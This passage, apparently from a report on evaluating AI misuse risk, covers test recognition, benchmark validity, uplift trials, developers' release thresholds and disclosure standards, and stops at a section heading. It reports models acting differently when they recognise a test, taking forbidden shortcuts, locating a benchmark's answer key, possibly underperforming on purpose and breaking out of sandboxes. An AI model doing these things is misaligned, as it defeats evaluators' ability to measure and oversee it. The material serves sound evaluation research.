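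A small experiment shows how quickly this behaviour can change between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (53% with it and 57% without). The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

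### Which claims survive recognition

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D,$$

where $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is the rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will do so in less than 10% of real use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is $5 - (-20) = 25\%$, and the claim is false.

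Averaging over more test runs doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when a request looks like a test. Suppose one model complies with every harmful request that looks like a test and none that looks real, while another complies with half of each kind. If an evaluator averages over equal numbers of both kinds, each model scores 50%. The evaluator has to score each kind separately to see the difference.

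A model's ability to recognise a test threatens claims about its willingness more than claims about what it can do. A model that can give a harmful answer can also refuse, so its compliance rate can change as soon as it notices signs of a test. A 95% refusal rate on harmful requests in a test may therefore not hold in ordinary use. But recognising a test can't give a model a skill it lacks. If the model completes a difficult task, evaluators can still report that it did so under those conditions, provided it didn't find the answer, as Opus 4.6 did on one BrowseComp question when it recognised the benchmark and located the answer key. Claims that a model lacks an ability are more vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform.

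Vishwarupe and colleagues propose checking whether a claim about willingness holds outside the test by repeating the tasks in realistic settings and removing suspected clues that the model is being tested, one at a time. The scoring rules have to stay the same, or a change in scoring could look like a change in behaviour. The method requires a realistic counterpart for each task, which some specially written red-teaming scenarios lack. Even in OpenAI's simulations based on real conversations, inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the test. Without a good comparison, the evaluator can report how the model behaved in the test but not how often it would behave that way in use.

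### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 public questions about hazardous biology, and it gets 60% right with refusals marked as wrong. A version without refusal training gets 70%. The developer then writes 200 new questions on the same subjects, and the original model gets 45%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Refusals marked as wrong | Without refusal training |
|---|---|---|
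| Public questions | 60% | 70% |
| Unseen questions | 45% | Not measured |

Subtracting 15 points for leaked questions and adding 10 for refusals, to give 55%, is valid only if removing refusals would help as much on the unseen questions as on the public ones. It might help less, because some of the ten-point gain may come from public questions whose answers the model had memorised. The 15-point drop is also uncertain. With 200 questions in each set, its 95% range is roughly 5 to 25 points, and the new questions may be harder. Having the same experts answer both sets would help to compare their difficulty.

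If the model refused 12% of the unseen questions, it would have scored between 45% and 57% had it answered them all. The developer may report this range, along with the set-up and the margin of error. If the developer's policy requires extra protections at 50%, it can't claim that the model is below the threshold. It needs to test the version without refusal training on the same questions. If that version scores 48%, the developer still has to rule out weak prompting, a small budget and deliberate underperformance before relying on the result.

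## Checking a measure against outside evidence

An evaluator who has ruled out leaked questions, refusals and weak prompting may still have measured something other than how much a model helps with misuse. To check, they can compare the model's score with results from other tests, the scores of people whose skills are known, later trials and real cases of misuse.

### Two subjects and two methods

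Evaluators get convergent and discriminant evidence by checking whether tests of the same ability rank models more alike than tests of different abilities do. But two tests may produce similar rankings only because both are multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs by several methods and arranging all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

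Suppose an evaluator gives many models a question set and a practical task in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity. The correlations below are invented. A value of 1 means two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are correlations between two runs of the same test.

| | Biology questions | Biology task | Cyber questions | Cyber task |
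|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | (0.95) | | | |
| Biology task | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Cyber questions | 0.80 | 0.45 | (0.95) | |
| Cyber task | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

The reliabilities are the highest values, as they should be. The two biology tests correlate 0.55 and the two cyber tests 0.50, which is some evidence of convergent validity because pairs that share neither subject nor method correlate less (0.40 and 0.45). But the two question sets correlate 0.80 and the two practical tasks 0.70, although they test different subjects. A model's score on the biology questions therefore predicts its score on the cyber questions better than its score on the biology task. The tests fail by Campbell and Fiske's criteria, as listed in the ergonomics paper *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), because tests that share a subject should correlate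 more strongly than tests that share only a method.

Real benchmarks seldom fit this design, because nobody has tested every subject by every method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. The paper drops eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compares how the rest rank the models. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it examines whether pairs of benchmarks agree because they share a subject or a scoring format. Both mattered, but the estimated effect of format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When scoring formats were divided only into those with an AI judge and all others, sharing a subject no longer made benchmarks agree more.

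Correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely, and some were close to zero or negative, so which of two models appears to have better safeguards could depend on the test. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because "refusal" may cover several different things. They also found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on answering harmless ones. A possible explanation is that models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

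### Misuse scores and general ability

A test of dangerous capability should also measure something more specific than general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score and compared it, across chat models of the time, with accuracy on WMDP, the public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports them as negative because it reverses the WMDP scores so that higher means safer. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure similar things.

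Newer data on benchmarks in general show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that scores for reasoning should be uncorrelated with scores for a distinct ability such as social intelligence. Few AI benchmarks could meet that standard. A more realistic requirement is that tests of one ability correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of another. Epoch's categories meet this requirement by a small margin.

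Researchers calculated some of these correlations in ways that inflate them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' performance on biology protocols against a capability score that includes results from LAB-Bench, another biology test. Epoch AI notes that its general index correlates with the benchmarks partly because it is calculated from them, and that a sample spanning several years also inflates correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test.

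Even a sound correlation of 0.875 is ambiguous. WMDP's biology questions may add little to what a general benchmark already measures, or the danger may rise with general ability, which is how Ren and colleagues interpret their result. A model that gets better at reading papers and diagnosing errors probably becomes more useful to everyone, including attackers. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

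One way to make progress is to remove the influence of general ability. If tests $x$ and $y$ correlate $r_{xy}$ with each other, and $r_{xg}$ and $r_{yg}$ with general ability, the correlation that remains among equally capable models is approximately

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that scores on a set of biology questions correlate 0.85 with general ability, scores on a practical biology task correlate 0.80 with general ability, and the two sets of scores correlate 0.80 with each other. General ability alone would produce a correlation of $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$ between the two tests. Controlling for general ability leaves a partial correlation of 0.38, so the tests share something else, perhaps knowledge of biology. Desai and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment but did not make one, so their results may partly reflect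 general ability.

Evaluators can also check a measure by changing one ability and leaving the others alone. Li and colleagues tested a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. It sharply lowered WMDP scores but largely preserved general ability. A pure measure of general ability would not have fallen so much, so WMDP measures some specific knowledge, although this doesn't show that the knowledge would help an attacker.

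A test that correlates strongly with a general capability index can still be useful. The correlation shows that the two rank models similarly, but a decision about release usually depends on whether a model has reached a particular level of capability. Even if a biology test ranked models exactly as the index did, developers would still need it to learn at what index score models begin to outscore virologists.

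Tests of safeguards behave differently from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to three attack methods had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 with general capability, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. This supports measuring capability and willingness separately, at least for 2024 models.

### Whether experts outscore novices

If a test measures skill in virology, trained virologists should do better on it than people without training. Psychologists call this comparison a known-groups test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports scores for the relevant groups on two sets of laboratory questions.

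| Test | Novices with internet | Experts with internet | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

Experts did three to four times as well as novices without AI, so both tests pass. Scores are low partly because of the format. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if the person selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Guessing may therefore account for much of the novices' 5.1% score.

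This comparison is also easy to pass. The novices who answered these questions came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, so the gap could reflect scientific education in general rather than knowledge of virology. Comparing virologists with plant biologists, for example, would be more informative. If the plant biologists did equally well, the test would be measuring general laboratory knowledge.

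Comparisons between known groups are less helpful for interpreting a model's score. People who can answer hard questions about failed experiments have usually spent years running experiments, so their scores are a fair sign of skills the test doesn't examine, such as handling cells without contaminating them. A language model, or a novice using one, can answer the questions without those skills. The novices with AI outscored the experts on both tests, but this does not show that they could do the experts' laboratory work.

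Evaluators can check a test by comparing its results across groups of models that are known to differ. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained some models with text about hazardous biology and others without it. Comparing such groups shows whether a test detects hazardous knowledge in a model, but not what a person could do with that knowledge.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

A useful measure should help people predict something they don't already know. Before the 2025 laboratory trial produced results, its organisers asked for forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

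| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the estimated differences are imprecise. The order seems robust, though, because it stayed the same in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasts.

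The clearest error was overestimating how often people would succeed with AI. The forecast was 27%, but 4 of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%. The trial also gives good reason to reject the forecasts' implied gain of about 15 percentage points, because its interval for the gain runs from about −9 to +6. In relative terms, though, the forecasters expected AI to slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

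METR concludes that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. Benchmarks may well have misled the forecasters, but they can't explain every error. The virologists expected 30% of people without AI to succeed, more than four times the actual rate, and a model's score on virology questions gives no reason to expect that. The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. Inferring uplift from a benchmark requires judging both how much the model knows and how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge, and either judgement can be wrong.

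A single trial can't establish how well benchmarks predict uplift, just as one student's results can't show whether an entrance exam predicts grades. Evaluators would need several trials with models of different ability. METR proposes running them about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. At that rate, ten trials would take five years, and by then the early ones would cover models that few people still used. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people to run the trials, not a lack of money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million.

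After learning the result, the forecasters also predicted how a repeat of the trial would turn out. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed using 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. A much higher rate would suggest that they had overcorrected.

Before the trial's result, forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% that a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the trial captures an important part of the risk. The forecasters' answers show that informed people believe so, which is weaker than evidence that laboratory success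 leads to outbreaks. The forecasters also saw each other's estimates before the second survey, so their closer agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Real cases as a criterion

Actual misuse might seem the obvious criterion for checking an evaluation, because it is the outcome that evaluations are supposed to anticipate. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a few important decisions. Some passwords that Claude had supposedly obtained did not work.

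Hacking puzzles and cyber ranges already tested some of the technical skills in this scenario, but neither usually includes operators who supervise attacks on many targets and decide which of the model's claims to believe. A safeguard test that scores single requests would also poorly represent a long campaign. The case therefore supports testing for cyberattacks, but shows that testing the model alone can leave out the people who correct its mistakes.

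The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes a July 2026 University of Cambridge study of the militant group Boko Haram. Its members had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, in combat operations and to design explosive devices. This case differs from the scenarios that dominate the biological and cyber tests because the attackers were an armed group with experience of violence rather than isolated novices, and the weapons were conventional.

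The militants also used several companies' models, whereas most evaluations test one model at a time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* criticizes earlier uplift trials for this, and its own participants had a choice of models. If one company's model refuses a request and another's answers it, separate tests of the two won't show what someone with access to both could do.

Developers' own misuse reports add more cases, including the five from September 2026 in which the users who worried Anthropic were scientists. An evaluator could compare such reports with a list of the scenarios already tested and add any that are missing. But as Ziosi and colleagues observe, most organisations have no systematic list to compare them with. (The Irish Times also mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but this happened during a cyber test and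 nobody was using them to attack the company.)

Known cases of misuse are a poor guide to how common each kind is, because some kinds are easier to detect. Suppose there are 100 clumsy attempts and 20 skilled ones, and a developer detects 50 of the clumsy attempts and one of the skilled ones. Skilled attempts will make up 2% of its records but 17% of all attempts. Developers also can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and they choose which detected cases to publish.

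A case shows that someone used AI, but not how much it helped. Without it, the militants might have designed similar devices from manuals, and the spies might have attacked the same organisations more slowly. Investigators can sometimes estimate this better by comparing a group's attacks before and after it adopted AI, although the group may also have gained money, people or experience in the same period.

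There are almost no cases of catastrophic misuse to learn from, and their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Righetti estimated the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without highly capable AI and 1.0% with it. The chance of four years without such an epidemic is 99.4% at the lower rate and 96.1% at the higher one, so four such years provide hardly any evidence about which rate is right. Evaluators can't get the missing evidence by experiment either, because testing the whole process would mean having someone build a biological weapon, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told The Irish Times.

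### Grading a study's validity

With so many incomplete kinds of evidence, readers need a way to judge how much a study supports a claim. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, developed a rubric for studies of a different risk, that developers can no longer predict or steer an AI system. It builds on the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues. Three raters answer a fixed list of questions about a study's construct validity, its content validity and its external validity, which is whether the findings hold outside the study. They score each of the three as reasonable, caution or insufficient and settle disagreements by majority vote. The scores then determine a label for the claim:

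- Any score of insufficient makes the evidence speculative.
- Mostly caution makes the claim weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the evidence goes against it.
- Mostly reasonable makes it highly plausible or highly implausible.

Uuk and colleagues graded studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and labeled each property by the quality and direction of the evidence rather than by a probability. None of the properties reached "highly plausible", and none of the 19 studies had high external validity.

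The rubric needs some changes for misuse. Its questions are about how a model behaves, so they don't cover whether a study compared people with and without the model, whether participants resembled the attacker, or whether the safeguards were in the state the claim assumes. The rubric does include a question about whether a model's recognition of a test could affect the results. For uplift trials, evaluators should add a similar question about the participants, who know whether they have AI. Uuk and colleagues leave out criterion validity because their subject has no accepted standard. For misuse, laboratory trials provide at least a partial standard for checking written tests.

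The table applies the adapted questions to the computer-based trial of novices. The narrow claim is that AI makes novices more accurate on biology tasks at a computer. The broad claim is that AI makes novices better able to produce a dangerous virus. The scores are illustrative, and other raters might assign different ones.

| Dimension and questions | Relevant evidence | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
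|---|---|---|---|
| Construct: Is there a comparison without AI? Do other measures agree? | The trial had a control group, and AI raised scores on seven of eight task sets, but the laboratory trial found no significant gain in completed work | Reasonable | Caution |
| Content: What did the tasks omit? Did anything irrelevant affect the scores? | The tasks ranged from troubleshooting to programming but involved no physical work; one set of instructions accidentally omitted a required section | Caution | Insufficient |
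| External: Do the participants, models and conditions match the claim? | Ten people did all the written tasks; participants knew whether they had AI and often did worse than the models alone; safeguards were on | Caution | Caution |

The narrow claim comes out as weakly plausible and the broad one as speculative, although the data are the same.

The one task set on which AI did not help, a virology design task, shows why the questions about content matter. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed much of what AI could have contributed. The result also suggests that part of the uplift on other task sets came from help with finding information, which an attacker who already had the right paper would not need.

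Small changes in scoring can change the labels. If raters decided that the omitted instructions affected too few results to matter and scored content as reasonable, the narrow claim's label would rise to highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues report a similar problem with one of their properties, a model's awareness of its own situation, which was highly implausible under strict scoring but could be weakly plausible under generous scoring.

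The rule about insufficient scores can also produce odd rankings. A study with two reasonable scores and one insufficient score counts as speculative, which places it below a study that scores only caution on all three. That ranking is sensible if the insufficient score concerns something essential to the claim, such as physical work in the broad claim above, but too harsh if the weakness only limits how far a sound result applies. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can hide useful information and that they have not validated the rubric, since nobody has an independent measure of how plausible loss of control is. Their raters also saw some of the same AI-generated lists of possible problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent raters would be.

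## Reporting a result and what it supports

Developers report misuse tests mainly to justify decisions about releasing a model. They have to show either that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which rules the risk out, or that it has the ability, which rules the risk in. A test that works well for the first purpose may be almost useless for the second.

### Why one test can't do both jobs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates the difference with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, because it could pass an easy test and still fail at harder work.

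Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% belief that a model could help a novice. Suppose also that 98% of models that could help would pass the test, but so would 60% of those that couldn't. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{can help} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.05,$$

$$P(\text{can help} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.62.$$

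A fail lowers the evaluator's belief from 50% to 5%, but a pass raises it only to 62%. To establish the risk, the evaluator needs a test that models without the ability almost never pass, such as a trial in which novices who use the model do much better at laboratory work than novices who don't.

A fail is more reassuring the harder the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. If they used weak prompts or left the safeguards on, perhaps 30% of the models that could help would fail. After a fail, the evaluator's belief that the model could help would then be 43% instead of 5%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that its results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. A lower bound can help to show that a risk exists, but it can't rule one out unless the testers also show that they came close to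 the model's full ability.

If a model passes the easy test and nobody has run a harder one, the developer has neither confirmed the risk nor ruled it out, and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

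Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied these protections to Claude Opus 4. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Other evidence included trials of attack planning, virology questions and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for requiring the protections, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model had not. The evidence justifies doubt about whether Opus 4 was below the threshold, which was all the policy required, but it would only weakly support a claim that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

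Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In a public social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would nevertheless have been "deeply irresponsible". The system card reports mixed results:

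| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
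| Ten hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | Four correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Seven experts with three to five hours each | An average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried |

The model beat the human average on the virology questions, so the result could not rule the risk out. It did not confirm the risk either, because GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High, also beat that average. The seven experts thought the agent would most help people who already had laboratory experience, but warned that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

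OpenAI based its decision partly on the trend. Its previous models were close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together cross it. This reasoning avoids the drawback of using only the previous model as a baseline. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence.

OpenAI was less cautious about cybersecurity. It judged the agent to be below the High threshold because its results were comparable to those of o3. No model could complete the simulated network attacks unaided or with hints, though several could when the testers supplied part of the solution. OpenAI acknowledged that these results, too, were probably lower bounds, yet it used them to rule out the cyber risk, which it had declined to do for biology. The models' poor progress on the larger network gives this judgement some support, but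 OpenAI still had to assume that better tools or prompts would not have raised the agent to the threshold.

### Biological and cyber findings in 2026

Anthropic's newer system cards use two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for making known kinds and CB-2 for making novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It found only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. They are good evidence against CB-2 capabilities if they would also stop a real attacker, but weaker evidence if a skilled user could notice and correct the errors.

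For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes an exercise in which teams used the model to write reports on scientific problems. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants in two scenarios said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These estimates and opinions suggest that the model saves time, but they are not a comparison with people who worked without it. The feasibility scores suggest that it doesn't yet produce a workable novel plan.

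thezvi agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed it. Without that, readers can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the threshold or was far below it. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of another Anthropic system card, the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. There is a good reason for this, since no single score can settle the question. However, it makes the decisions harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so readers who compare findings over time need to know which version applied.

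Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers looked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Because these vulnerabilities were already public, Mythos 5.2 may have seen some in training. A Mozilla engineer reported that it roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser, which is more relevant to finding new flaws. Neither result shows that the model can carry out a complete attack on a defended organisation.

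### A worked validity argument

A validity argument sets out every step from a score to a conclusion and the assumption each step requires. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* does something similar for a different risk, that a model itself might act against its developer's intentions. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Developers could set out their arguments about misuse in the same way.

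Suppose a developer claims that "this model does not meaningfully help novices make a biological agent". Its evidence is that the model scored 20% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22%.

| Step | Conclusion | Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The model is no better than experts at virology troubleshooting | The testers drew out its full ability and graded it correctly | Refusals, weak prompts or deliberate underperformance lowered the score |
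| From ability to help | The model can't meaningfully help a novice | A novice gains little from a model that does no better than an expert, and the test covers every important kind of help | A novice knows far less than an expert, or the model helps with something the test omits |
| From help to risk | Releasing the model won't make an attack more likely | Novices are the only attackers who matter, and nobody can improve the model after release | Experts benefit, or someone retrains the model |

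The weakest step in the argument is from what a model can do to how much it would help someone. Novices with internet access scored about 5% on the same test, so a model that scores 20% can answer about four times as many questions as they can. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes performance below the expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. That threshold makes sense for a claim that a model can't replace an expert, but the novices' own score is safer for a claim about novices. *STREAM* uses a novice threshold in its example. Even a model that scored below novices could help them with tasks the test leaves out, such as planning.

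Today's leading models score well above both groups, so a developer can't begin the argument with a low score. It could instead cite the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no significant gain. This strengthens the inference from what a model can do to how much it helps people, because the researchers observed novices directly. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. To apply the result to a current model, the developer also has to assume that newer models help no more than those of 2025. That is doubtful because newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled participants. Anthropic's planning trials also showed large gains at an earlier stage of an attack.

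The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that models of mid-2025 probably didn't triple the rate at which novices completed this laboratory work. The developer would need further evidence to make a release decision, because a result about novices isn't evidence about experts.

A developer that wanted to show that the risk exists would need different assumptions. Weak prompting would no longer undermine the first step, because it can only lower a score, but leaked questions would, because they can raise it. The developer would also have to show that a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

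### What readers need to know

Readers need enough detail to judge each assumption in an argument like this. The first recommendation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), is to state the purpose of an evaluation and the setting it is meant to inform. The table lists what else a misuse report should disclose and compares it with version 1 of *STREAM*, which covers automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

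| Disclosure | Why readers need it | What *STREAM* requests |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | To judge whether the tasks fit the attacker | The actor, the route to harm and the abilities of concern |
| Participants and their expertise | To judge whom the result applies to | Details of human graders and of the people who set the baseline |
| Instructions | To see what testers were looking for | How testers prompted the model, but not the instructions for human red-teamers |
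| Safeguards on or off | To separate ability from refusal | Which safeguards were active |
| Elicitation | To judge whether a low score means low ability | The techniques used, in enough detail to assess them |
| Judge error | To know whether the counted successes are real | Agreement between human graders, and whether anyone checked an automated grader |
| Baselines | To see what the model adds | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for it |
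| Uncertainty | To know whether a difference could be chance | Margins of error and the number of test runs |

*STREAM* has 28 criteria, refined with advice from 23 outside experts. Under several criteria not listed above, developers should give an example question, state in advance which scores would rule a capability in or out, report any notable disagreements about the results, and say how much time they had to interpret the results before release. But *STREAM* measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a bad test in full. It also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, which provide some of the strongest evidence about misuse.

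Reed and colleagues assessed the reports for three models released in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against *STREAM*. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, then all three researchers settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. The best-documented test in each report met a smaller share, at least partly meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

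None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described elicitation or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions. On the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

One of the study's examples shows how an omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer, but when SecureBio used its harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, but readers could not have known that it might hide an improvement. Reed and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they add human scores to Google DeepMind's results. They acknowledge that the human virology score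 comes from the harder format and the model's from the easier one, so that comparison favours the model.

The study covers only three reports, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed, so reports from other companies at the time were probably worse. It can't show how well the system cards of 2026 comply with *STREAM*. The researchers also helped write *STREAM*, and other people might apply its criteria differently.

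### Secrecy and outside review

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed threat model could show an attacker which route experts consider most promising. Anthropic gave few details of its threat models when it activated the stronger protections, to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training.

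*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological evaluations. The public would see the participants' profile, example tasks, main findings and limitations. Trusted organisations would also see the full threat model and detailed methods. Developers would share specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets only in confidence.

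Developers can usually still publish a threat model, because they can describe the attacker without describing the attack. *STREAM*'s model answer gives the attacker's education and a budget of about $15,000 without naming a pathogen. Developers can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts redacted, and Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

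*STREAM* proposes confidential outside review for details that have to stay secret. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the public report. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend a confidential annex for regulators on the risk that a developer's own staff might misuse its models.

Readers of such a review need to know whether the tasks match the threat model and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Confirmation that a threat model exists is of little use to them by itself. It also helps if reviewers can publish without the developer's involvement, as SecureBio has done after pre-release testing of models such as GPT-5.5.

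Developers can also withhold information to protect the company rather than the public. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic explains that the full version contains proprietary information and preliminary analyses as well as information that could help attackers. Only the last of these reasons is about preventing misuse. If developers gave the reason for each redaction, readers could better judge whether important evidence was missing.

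### What laws and official codes require

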